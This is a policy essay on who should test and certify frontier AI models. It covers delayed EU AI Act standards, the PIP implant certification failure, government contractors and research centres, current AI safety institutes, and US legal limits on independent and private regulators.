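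Roberts and Ziosi conclude that standards organisations should handle "trailing-edge" problems, which experts already understand well, and work with newer institutions that can write "leading-edge" technical specifications. For instance, a standard might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities, while a government AI institute keeps the list of tests up to date. This division of labour is sensible, but some of the newer institutions have conflicts of interest. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, is a consortium of the developers themselves. Standards organisations might also handle a more technical problem, such as protecting models from theft, better than they handle bias.

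### Why the standards are late

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to produce AI standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that they adopted the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, and that it took legal effect on 14 October. The European Parliament reports that the other standards were still in development in October.

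EN 18286 covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to control its design, testing and records. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. A provider that follows it still has to show by other means that its AI system is accurate and secure.

The Commission caused part of the delay by making its first request before legislators had finished the Act. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, adds that the standards organisations had limited resources and a tight timetable, and that the committee is one of the largest and most varied in the history of European standards. The committee also had to cover requirements that no international standard addressed.

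Existing international standards did not always fit the Act. The European Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's management standard for AI, as a way to meet Article 17 because its purpose and concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO's standard helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect people whom an AI system might harm. In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and also found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

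In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passes its public enquiry now skips the usual final vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version. A smaller group was to finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members feared this would undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because much of a private committee's legitimacy depends on broad agreement. Companies may also have spent a lot of money complying with the first version before the committee addresses an objection to it.

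Later revisions could be slow as well. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) notes that ISO and the IEC typically revise standards every five years, though a committee can start sooner. A standard on record-keeping may stay useful for that long, but a list of dangerous-capability tests would probably become outdated sooner.

Companies complained that they couldn't prepare for standards that didn't exist. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, which wanted lawmakers to delay some of the high-risk rules until guidance and standards were ready. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties for sensitive uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated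 products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Slow progress in setting up national authorities also contributed to the postponement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply whether or not the standards are ready. This is wise, because tying the start date to the standards would have let a committee full of industry experts postpone the law by working slowly. But high-risk systems put on the market before those dates will mostly escape the Act unless their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

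The Act also lets the European Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards are missing or inadequate. In its reply to an official inquiry in February 2026, the Commission said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. The EU chose to postpone the law rather than replace the private standards with public specifications.

### Private documents with legal force

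The main ruling on the legal status of harmonised standards arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction built the centre on crushed stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. Repairs cost about €1.5 million, and the builder sued Irish Asphalt. Because the case involved a European standard for crushed stone, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the European Court of Justice whether it could interpret such a standard.

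In 2016 the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards. A harmonised standard forms part of EU law once its reference appears in the Official Journal, even though a private organisation wrote it. The Court's reasoning relies on the Commission to monitor how the standards organisations work.

People ought to be able to read standards that are part of the law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for four standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused, citing the standards organisations' commercial interests. The two non-profits challenged the refusal, and in the March 2024 judgment on free access, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards.

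That judgment gives people a right to request these standards from the Commission, but it didn't end their sale. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists EN 18286 for sale as a download. Standards organisations use sales to fund their work, so if copies were free, the committees would need other funding.

The drafting is much harder to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration in EU institutions. The group said that large technology companies dominated the AI committee, and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied that it doesn't have this information either. The committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The Commission also argued that drafts and minutes aren't part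 of the law, so the 2024 judgment doesn't cover them.

The secrecy makes the complaint about industry dominance hard to assess. The Commission cites a questionnaire in which campaign groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. But a headcount doesn't show who has the time to write and defend a text, and an independent expert may have corporate clients. To improve the balance, the EU gives the European consumer group grants averaging €1.37 million a year for all its standards work. A small-business group also chairs the working group responsible for the quality management standard. These organisations still say that long procedures and high costs make it hard to take part.

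On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her recommendations aren't binding.

Seven Commission officials observe the committee but can't vote. They can explain the law but don't draft the standards. The Commission's main power is to refuse to publish a finished standard's reference in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can also object after publication. Because the standards are already so late, the Commission will be under pressure to accept mediocre ones.

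### The breast implants that passed inspection

Certificates can fail even when the standard is sound. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants that surgeons gave to about 300,000 women worldwide. It was approved to use a medical silicone gel, but it filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. A British review in 2012 found that PIP implants were two to six times as likely to rupture or leak as other brands.

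PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that PIP paid. TÜV Rheinland checked PIP's quality management system and the design file for the implants. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP's staff hid the industrial gel before the auditors arrived. TÜV Rheinland didn't test the implants or inspect PIP's business records, although comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it made would probably have exposed the fraud.

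French government inspectors discovered the industrial gel in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures, and took the implants off the market. Public oversight was slow, since the fraud had been going on for years. But the inspectors looked at what was in the factory, while TÜV Rheinland had relied on what PIP chose to show it.

PIP went bankrupt, and a French court sentenced its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison. Many of the women sued TÜV Rheinland, which replied that PIP had deceived it too. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, took her claim to Germany's highest civil court, which asked the Court of Justice what EU law required of notified bodies. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. They had to take all necessary steps only if evidence suggested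 that a device might not comply. The court left the question of whether they owed patients compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost her case in Germany.

French courts took longer to reach the opposite result. A court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. In May 2021, 11 years after the fraud came to light, the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Certifiers have a weak financial reason to inspect more carefully when their liability can stay unsettled for a decade.

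The EU's medical device regulation of 2017 closed several of the gaps. Notified bodies must now make at least one unannounced visit to manufacturers of riskier devices every five years, on top of annual audits, and test samples. A dishonest manufacturer could still have years between unannounced visits. A lead auditor should normally not audit the same manufacturer for more than three consecutive years. Experts from the Commission and other member states also help assess a notified body before its own government can designate it.

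The PIP case is directly relevant to EN 18286 because PIP had a certified quality management system throughout the fraud. An AI company could depart from its own paperwork more easily than PIP did, since replacing one model with another leaves no physical materials to hide, such as PIP's drums of gel. An auditor would need to test the version customers are using, without warning the company first.

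Stricter rules also made certifiers scarcer. Many device makers struggled to get certificates under the new regulation. In 2023, EU legislators feared device shortages and gave most older products until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply. The AI Act's duties for medical devices begin in August 2028, and many of the same notified bodies will have to assess devices under both laws.

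## A public regulator that hires contractors

In the PIP case, government inspectors found what a paid certifier had missed. A government that doesn't want to depend on such certifiers can run the checks itself and buy only the labour and equipment it lacks. Officials decide what to test and whether the results are good enough, and contractors do the technical work.

Suppose an agency wants to know whether a new model from Tern, the fictional developer, could help somebody make a dangerous virus. The agency employs two biologists and needs twelve, so it hires a laboratory for three months to question the model and measure how useful the answers are. The agency's own biologists repeat a few of the tests, and an official decides whether Tern may release the model. Tern can't dismiss the laboratory over a bad result, because the government hired it.

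### Why the state might keep the judgement

In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, 2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that private governance would erode the state's own competence, as officials lost touch with experts and legislators grew complacent. The government would then be even less able to regulate AI and have more reason to outsource. Leicht adds that private verifiers have no power to stop a reckless release. Lawsuits come after the release, and developers who expect their next model to transform the world may not fear them much. He would accept private governance only if the state expanded its own expertise at the same time.

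Leicht describes a plausible mechanism but doesn't measure any decline. Kruck's study of credit ratings gives him some support, because regulators who wanted to stop relying on the ratings found few substitutes. But the same argument applies to contractors, since an agency that contracts out every test may learn little more than one that reads a verifier's reports.

Government also employs people whose knowledge is hard to find elsewhere. At a Senate hearing soon after the Hugging Face attack, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University pointed out that the government has biologists and nuclear weapons experts, many of them in the national laboratories (the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It’s Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*). Much of what the weapons experts know is secret, and a private evaluator without that knowledge might not recognise a nuclear secret in a model's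 output.

### Which tests belong to government

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine existing oversight regimes, eight American and one European. They cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and power grids. From these cases they drew three steps for deciding who should audit advanced AI:

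1. Judge how critical the audit is. It is more critical if outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risk is uncertain, the developer's claims are expensive to verify, or the information is sensitive. A critical audit needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Judge who could do it efficiently. This depends on who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access, and on how many audits there will be. A large number of routine checks favours private firms.
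3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both judgements.

Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons is critical, so public staff should take part directly, especially if the testers need to examine the model's inner workings. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, could check whether a developer keeps proper risk records or run standard question sets through the model's ordinary interface.

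A public agency could plausibly examine every frontier model, because only a small number of developers make them. American officials can't do the same for radio devices, which come in far too many types to test.

The regulator would need a lot of people. Stein and colleagues count about 1,800 public staff who audit aircraft safety and 1,200 who audit medical devices, at least 70 per cent of them technical specialists. For securities they count about 30, few of them specialists. They scale each figure to an American AI industry with revenue of $25 billion a year. The results range from fewer than 30 people to 2,000, and they settle on "100s". The industry has since grown well beyond $25 billion, though they warn that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits.

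The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work, which is a serious limitation because it uses these industries as models. For example, it treats aviation as a case of heavy public involvement, yet the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the checking, and that arrangement failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. The three steps are still a sensible way to divide the work, because they direct scarce public staff to the tests where a mistake would do the most harm.

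### What American agencies may not buy

Federal law already limits how much judgement an agency can hand to a contractor. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *7.503 Policy* (2026), part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, bans contracts for "inherently governmental functions". These include commanding troops, deciding what a regulation says and approving federal licences and inspections.

Contractors can generally do work close to these functions, such as providing inspection services, helping to develop regulations and advising officials on what the law means. If Congress required a licence to release a frontier model, a contractor could test the model and write the report, but an official would have to approve the licence.

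An official can still sign the report without understanding it, and the rule would then ensure little more than a signature. The regulation acknowledges this danger, stating that permitted work can come close to a governmental function because of how the contractor performs it or how the agency manages it. For such work, the Defense Department's supplement, DFARS, goes further. Before signing the contract, the contracting officer must determine that the department can't reasonably supply its own people, that its staff will oversee the contractor, and that they will perform the governmental functions themselves. The agency must also address any conflict of interest.

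These rules cover only work that the government buys. They wouldn't limit what an IVO could decide under the FRONTIER Act, because the IVO wouldn't be a government contractor. The limit there would have to come from the private nondelegation doctrine.

### Three ways to hire outsiders

An agency can buy technical work through an ordinary service contract, a government-owned laboratory that a contractor runs, or a federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC). The table shows how they usually differ.

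| | Service contract | Contractor-run laboratory | Research centre (FFRDC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best suited to | A job the agency can describe in advance | Work that needs large or secret facilities | Long-term research and advice |
| Who owns the site? | Usually the contractor | Government | Government or the operator |
| Relationship | Until the job ends | Often decades | Up to five years at a time, renewable |
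| Can it seek other work? | Yes | With the agency's consent | Only within strict limits |
| Example | Outside analysts for the NRC | Los Alamos | The Aerospace Corporation |

A service contract is the simplest choice, but the agency has to know what it wants. That is often difficult with frontier AI, because an agency can hardly invite bids for a test that hasn't been developed. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements, including its evaluations for severe risks, rely on methods that don't exist yet.

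An FFRDC suits open-ended work better. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*, a university, a non-profit or a company can run one. The centre gets unusual access to the government's data, staff and buildings, and to its suppliers' secrets. In return, it must avoid conflicts of interest and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. A companion rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces, bars it from competing with ordinary companies for federal contracts, because it could use the secrets it learns about them as an adviser to win business.

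An institution can fit two columns of the table. Los Alamos, for example, is both an Energy Department laboratory run under contract and an FFRDC. Under a clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federally Funded Research and Development Center Sponsoring Agreement* (2024), the contract to operate such a laboratory can also make the laboratory an FFRDC.

Regulators have used research centres too. In 1987 the NRC set one up at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas to help it review plans for a nuclear waste repository. The Energy Department was going to apply for the licence, and its national laboratories were working on the application, so the NRC needed experts elsewhere. AI creates a similar problem, because the national laboratories are natural places to test models for weapons risks but some are also partners of the developers. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI agreed to put one of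 its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

### The bomb laboratories

The contractor-run laboratory dates from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In 1943 the US Army needed physicists who would never have joined the civil service. It built a laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, which the University of California ran under contract, employing the staff. The chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Army owned both sites and decided what they were for.

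The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, took over in January 1947 and kept the arrangement. It began with roughly 4,000 civilian employees and nearly 38,000 contractor employees.

Government still made the largest decisions. In October 1949, a committee of scientific advisers under Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later, President Truman ordered the work to go ahead. In 1952 the Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, partly because critics thought Los Alamos was too slow. The two laboratories have since checked each other's designs, which helps officials who couldn't check the designs on their own. An AI regulator could copy this cheaply by having two contractors test the same model without seeing each other's results.

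The comparison is limited because these laboratories designed weapons for the government, whereas an AI regulator would judge products that belong to powerful companies. The Air Force's missile programme is a closer precedent.

### How an adviser became a competitor

In 1953 the engineers Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge left Hughes Aircraft and founded Ramo-Wooldridge with money from Thompson Products, an aircraft parts maker. Both men then sat on a committee that advised the Air Force to speed up work on a long-range nuclear missile. The Air Force had few engineers who could manage such a project, so in 1954 it hired Ramo-Wooldridge to direct the technical work.

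Other companies built the Atlas missile and had to show Ramo-Wooldridge their designs. They feared that Ramo-Wooldridge would use what it learned to compete with them. The Air Force barred the company from making hardware for the missiles it supervised, but it could still compete for other work. In 1958 the company merged with Thompson Products. Its missile division became a subsidiary, Space Technology Laboratories, which also built space probes.

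The arrangement worked technically, and Atlas was ready for use in 1959, only five years after the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge. But the company's rivals kept complaining, and that year a House committee recommended turning the subsidiary into a non-profit. The Air Force instead helped to found a separate non-profit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960. Many of the subsidiary's engineers moved there, and the merged company, later called TRW, became freer to compete for hardware contracts.

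The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that builds no rockets itself, reviews those built by other companies and advises the government on whether they are ready to launch. An AI regulator needs much the same service, and should expect a conflict of interest if it hires a firm that also sells tests or safety software to developers. Non-profit status removes only the adviser's interest in selling hardware. The Aerospace Corporation still depended on the Air Force for nearly all its income, so it had reasons to tell Air Force officials what they wanted to hear.

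### Public AI institutes today

Britain relies most heavily on its own employees. In 2025 its AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and it advertised technical jobs at salaries of up to about £145,000. It tests models before and after release and buys some specialist help. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on developers' cooperation.

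The American equivalent, CAISI, also works through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Developers often supply models with reduced safeguards, or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can take place in classified facilities. CAISI also works with outside organizations such as the non-profit OpenMined, with which it has a project on testing models while keeping data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

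That is better access than most outsiders get, but CAISI may not have the resources to use it fully. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University says in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) that the government has less staff and computing power for rigorous testing than the companies do. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. The Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. At Thomas's benchmark of $1 million for an AI engineer, $100 million would pay for 100 engineers, with nothing left for computing.

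Outsiders also can't easily tell how well the reviews work. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September 2026 that the standards for the government's voluntary pre-release reviews were confidential. Neither side had to publish the results or even say that a review had happened.

The European Union has the firmest legal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether it complies when the developer's documents don't show this, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many did other work, such as promoting AI. That year it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for technical help. Five of the six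 lots covered risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test AI agents.

The European approach is closest of the three to this design, because officials can compel access, buy expertise and impose fines themselves. But €9 million is a small sum for work on five kinds of risk, so the AI Office may not be able to use all its legal powers.

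### Cantwell's standards and Jayapal's charters

Two Democrats proposed stronger public authority over frontier AI in October 2026. One of them, Senator Maria Cantwell, would have NIST write enforceable safety standards and would forbid the release of a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). MeriTalk reports that government and independent experts would keep testing the models, and that developers would have to give qualified testers the access they need.

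Cantwell's plan resembles the hypothetical test of Tern if the government hires the auditors, but if developers hire them, the auditors again have a conflict of interest because the companies they audit are paying them.

Cantwell's plan would also change NIST, which mostly writes voluntary guidance. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* welcomes NIST's role for that reason, even though Cantwell wants the standards to be enforceable. Companies may also talk less freely to NIST once a breach of its standards can keep a model off the market.

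Representative Pramila Jayapal's framework goes much further and would require AI companies to hold a federal charter, as national banks do, and renew it every ten years. Congress would approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would handle the rest. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies would have to prove that high-risk systems are safe in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before releasing them. Certified non-profits could join officials in testing systems already in use. Charter fees would fund the authority, so it wouldn't need an annual appropriation, though its income would still come from the industry.

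Requiring tests to be run in government facilities would keep them under public control, but somebody would have to build and staff the facilities first. Asking Congress to approve each large company also seems unwise, because members would be voting on individual firms, including their own donors.

Neither proposal was a bill when it appeared. Cantwell's has better prospects, because she is likely to chair the Commerce Committee once Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majority at 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes most bills need.

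### Pay, speed and dependence

Most American civil service salaries are capped just below $200,000, about a fifth of Thomas's benchmark. Britain's institute has shown that some specialists will accept that for a few years because the work is interesting and the access is rare, but a regulator can't count on hundreds of them doing so.

Contractors can pay more than government agencies, since federal rules let them charge the government for salaries of over $600,000. Higher pay is one of the main attractions of an FFRDC, but it also causes resentment. In 1965 a House subcommittee criticised the Aerospace Corporation for its pay and spending. Even $600,000 is well below what frontier developers offer their best researchers, so the government would probably get good evaluators but few of the people who know how to build the models.

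Hiring is slow as well. Federal agencies take about 100 days on average to fill a job, and a security clearance can add months. An existing contractor could supply a team in weeks if its people already had clearances. Creating a new research centre takes much longer. NIST announced plans for a cybersecurity research centre in April 2013 and in September 2014 chose MITRE, a non-profit, to run it. Developers could release several generations of AI models in that time, so CAISI would do better to start with an existing centre.

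Delay matters most when the law sets a deadline, as the Gottheimer and Lawler bill would for the National Security Agency's reviews. MeriTalk reports that a developer would be free to release its model if the agency missed the deadline. Legislators have good reason to stop a slow agency from blocking products indefinitely, but under this rule an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

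Dependence on contractors is the hardest of the three problems to solve, because it results from solving the other two. The Energy Department inherited the bomb laboratories' system of using contractors and relied on the aerospace company Rockwell to run Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant in Colorado. Owning the plant and employing its operator didn't ensure that officials knew what was happening there. The department paid Rockwell performance bonuses while the company was breaking environmental laws. The FBI raided the plant in 1989, and Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid an $18.5 million fine.

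The best protection is to keep enough technical work inside government for officials to notice when a contractor is wrong. Stein and colleagues advise public institutes to build their skills by doing audits themselves. A regulator might run the most dangerous tests with its own staff, repeat a sample of its contractors' tests, and own the data and software so that it could replace a contractor. A legislature that chose contractors to keep the civil service small may not want to pay for this.

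CAISI also has little protection from its own government. It has no statute of its own, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute. A later secretary could rename it again, or redirect its tests, without asking Congress.

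## Whether private bodies resist political pressure

The main political argument for private oversight starts from the fact that CAISI's officials answer to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. Suppose Tern, the fictional developer, needs a federal licence to release a model, and its chief executive has just insulted the president on television. An official who wants to please the president can delay the licence without refusing it, by asking for another month of tests and then another, while a friendlier company gets its licence in a week.

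If a private board runs the tests and the president can't dismiss its members, the official can still block the model. But he has to overrule the board's result, and a journalist or a judge can ask him why. This makes favouritism easier to see and harder to defend, but only if the board is willing to reach results that officials dislike.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A federal judge in the Northern District of California found that the American government punished the AI developer Anthropic in 2026 for criticising it (*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for defence work always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, saw no security risk in these restrictions. It gave the company a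 top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, because it thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and existing law didn't address what AI makes possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

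More than an hour before the deadline expired, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth also barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

On 27 August the court held that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have let the company respond before acting. The government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions. Like any customer, the department could choose another supplier, but it couldn't organise a boycott.

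A month later Anthropic lost a parallel case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which voted two to one to uphold a designation under a different statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) says the statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product's design or operation. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" and did not disagree with the Californian ruling, but they thought motive irrelevant. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of defence work, but not out of the rest of government.

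On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported it, warning that the ruling lets any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

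If the ruling stands, it could also cause trouble for private verifiers. A verifier might require models to refuse to choose human targets without supervision. A developer that trained its model to refuse in order to keep its certificate could lose its defence business for complying.

### The export controls on Fable 5

The Commerce Department's export controls, which took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June, came more quickly and are harder to judge. Thomas recounts that the government lifted them, and its restrictions on OpenAI, after informal negotiations.

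In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball complains that officials imposed global export controls "with about 90 minutes' notice". He had been the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan, so he isn't a natural opponent of the administration. He attributes the controls to real security concerns, politics, and ignorance of frontier AI. He also says officials kept changing their explanation before settling on Anthropic's decision to give SK Telecom, a South Korean company, access to its models. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, thinks the administration overreacted because it felt left out.

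These are commentators' readings, and Ball was about to join one of Anthropic's competitors. Officials also had a legitimate reason to ask whether customers could get around the filters that make Fable 5 refuse dangerous requests. The case that this was political punishment is therefore much weaker than in the Pentagon dispute. But the episode shows how informal the government's power can be. Leicht says developers give way early because they fear something worse, so nobody finds out whether the threat was lawful.

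In these two episodes, the Pentagon used its power as a buyer and Commerce used its power over exports. Neither involved a licence to release a model. The government would keep both powers if a private verifier took over pre-release testing, so a buffer limited to testing would have stopped neither action. Congress could require any agency to give written reasons, open to challenge in court, before restricting a certified model. The executive would concede far more under that rule than by letting a private laboratory run tests.

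Leicht makes a more modest case for private evaluators, although in 2025 he warned against outsourcing AI governance. Intelligence agencies gain control over AI by arguing that only they have the expertise to judge it. An executive order already has the National Security Agency help decide which models need special attention, and it gives the government early access to them. If outside evaluators are visibly better at the job, the agencies' argument is weaker, and officials who would rather not decide these questions have an excuse to stay out. He admits that none of this is "government-proof" if officials are determined to take over. His argument is strongest where well-meaning officials would gradually take control, which may be the more common danger.

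### What the Supreme Court decided in Slaughter

Congress traditionally protected regulators from political interference by creating independent agencies, whose members the president could dismiss only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) because keeping them was inconsistent with his priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress can't protect FTC commissioners in this way, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

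Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president alone, who relies on officers to carry out the laws and must be able to dismiss them because he is responsible for what they do. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which Roberts counted as executive power. He added that commissioners protected from dismissal don't escape politics, because Congress gains the influence that the president loses.

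Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey’s Executor Overturned* (2026) summarises the main objections. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, argued that other safeguards, such as rules requiring members from both parties, mean little if the president can dismiss anybody. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that the president now controls how agencies use the wide powers Congress has given them over the years to make rules and judge disputes. He wants the courts to shrink those powers.

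The ruling has exceptions, but most won't help an AI regulator. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court held five to four that the president needs a substantial reason to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, and must first give the governor notice and a chance to respond. The majority relied on the history of national banks going back to the country's founding. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that this was "in serious tension" with *Slaughter*, according to Talking Points Memo. A new AI agency has no such history to rely on.

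Another, more promising exception is for bodies that Congress creates but that hold no executive power. The Court gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples. It also distinguished enforcing the law from powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might still be able to protect an institute that only tests models and reports the results, though the Court hasn't decided such a case. An institute that fined developers would look much more like the FTC.

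### How much power a private body may hold

Thomas concludes from *Slaughter* that independence now has to come from a private board. But the private nondelegation doctrine limits what such a board can do. The doctrine grew out of two cases about coal, and courts still disagree about how it applies to horse racing.

| Case | Private body | Government's control over it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
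| *Carter Coal* (1936) | Coal producers and miners | No official had to approve their terms | Struck down |
| *Adkins* (1940) | Boards of coal producers | A commission could approve, reject or change their prices | Upheld |
| *Alpine v. FINRA* (2024) | FINRA | The SEC could review an expulsion only after it took effect | Expulsion blocked until review |
| *Consumers' Research* (2025) | Administrator of a telephone subsidy fund | A federal agency set the final charge | Upheld |
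| Horse racing, Fifth Circuit (2026) | Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority | The FTC could change rules but had less control over enforcement | Rules upheld, enforcement struck down |
| Horse racing, Sixth Circuit | The same authority | The same | Law upheld |

In *Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court considered a law that let the larger producers, together with miners' representatives, set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers could use it against their competitors. Congress then passed a new law that let producers propose minimum prices but left the decision to a federal commission. The Court accepted that version in *Adkins*.

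The *Consumers' Research* case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. A private administrator estimates what the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set a charge on telephone companies. The challengers complained that the Commission approved the estimates without scrutiny. The Court answered that private recommendations must not take effect without an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2026). This standard favours private rule-writers, because an agency needn't show that it considered a recommendation carefully before approving it.

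Courts are stricter about enforcement. FINRA wanted to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, under a fast procedure that would have shut it out of the industry before the SEC had reviewed the case. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit ordered FINRA to wait for the SEC's review before any expulsion. The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers alone, but an AI SRO that wanted to suspend a developer would have to take account of it.

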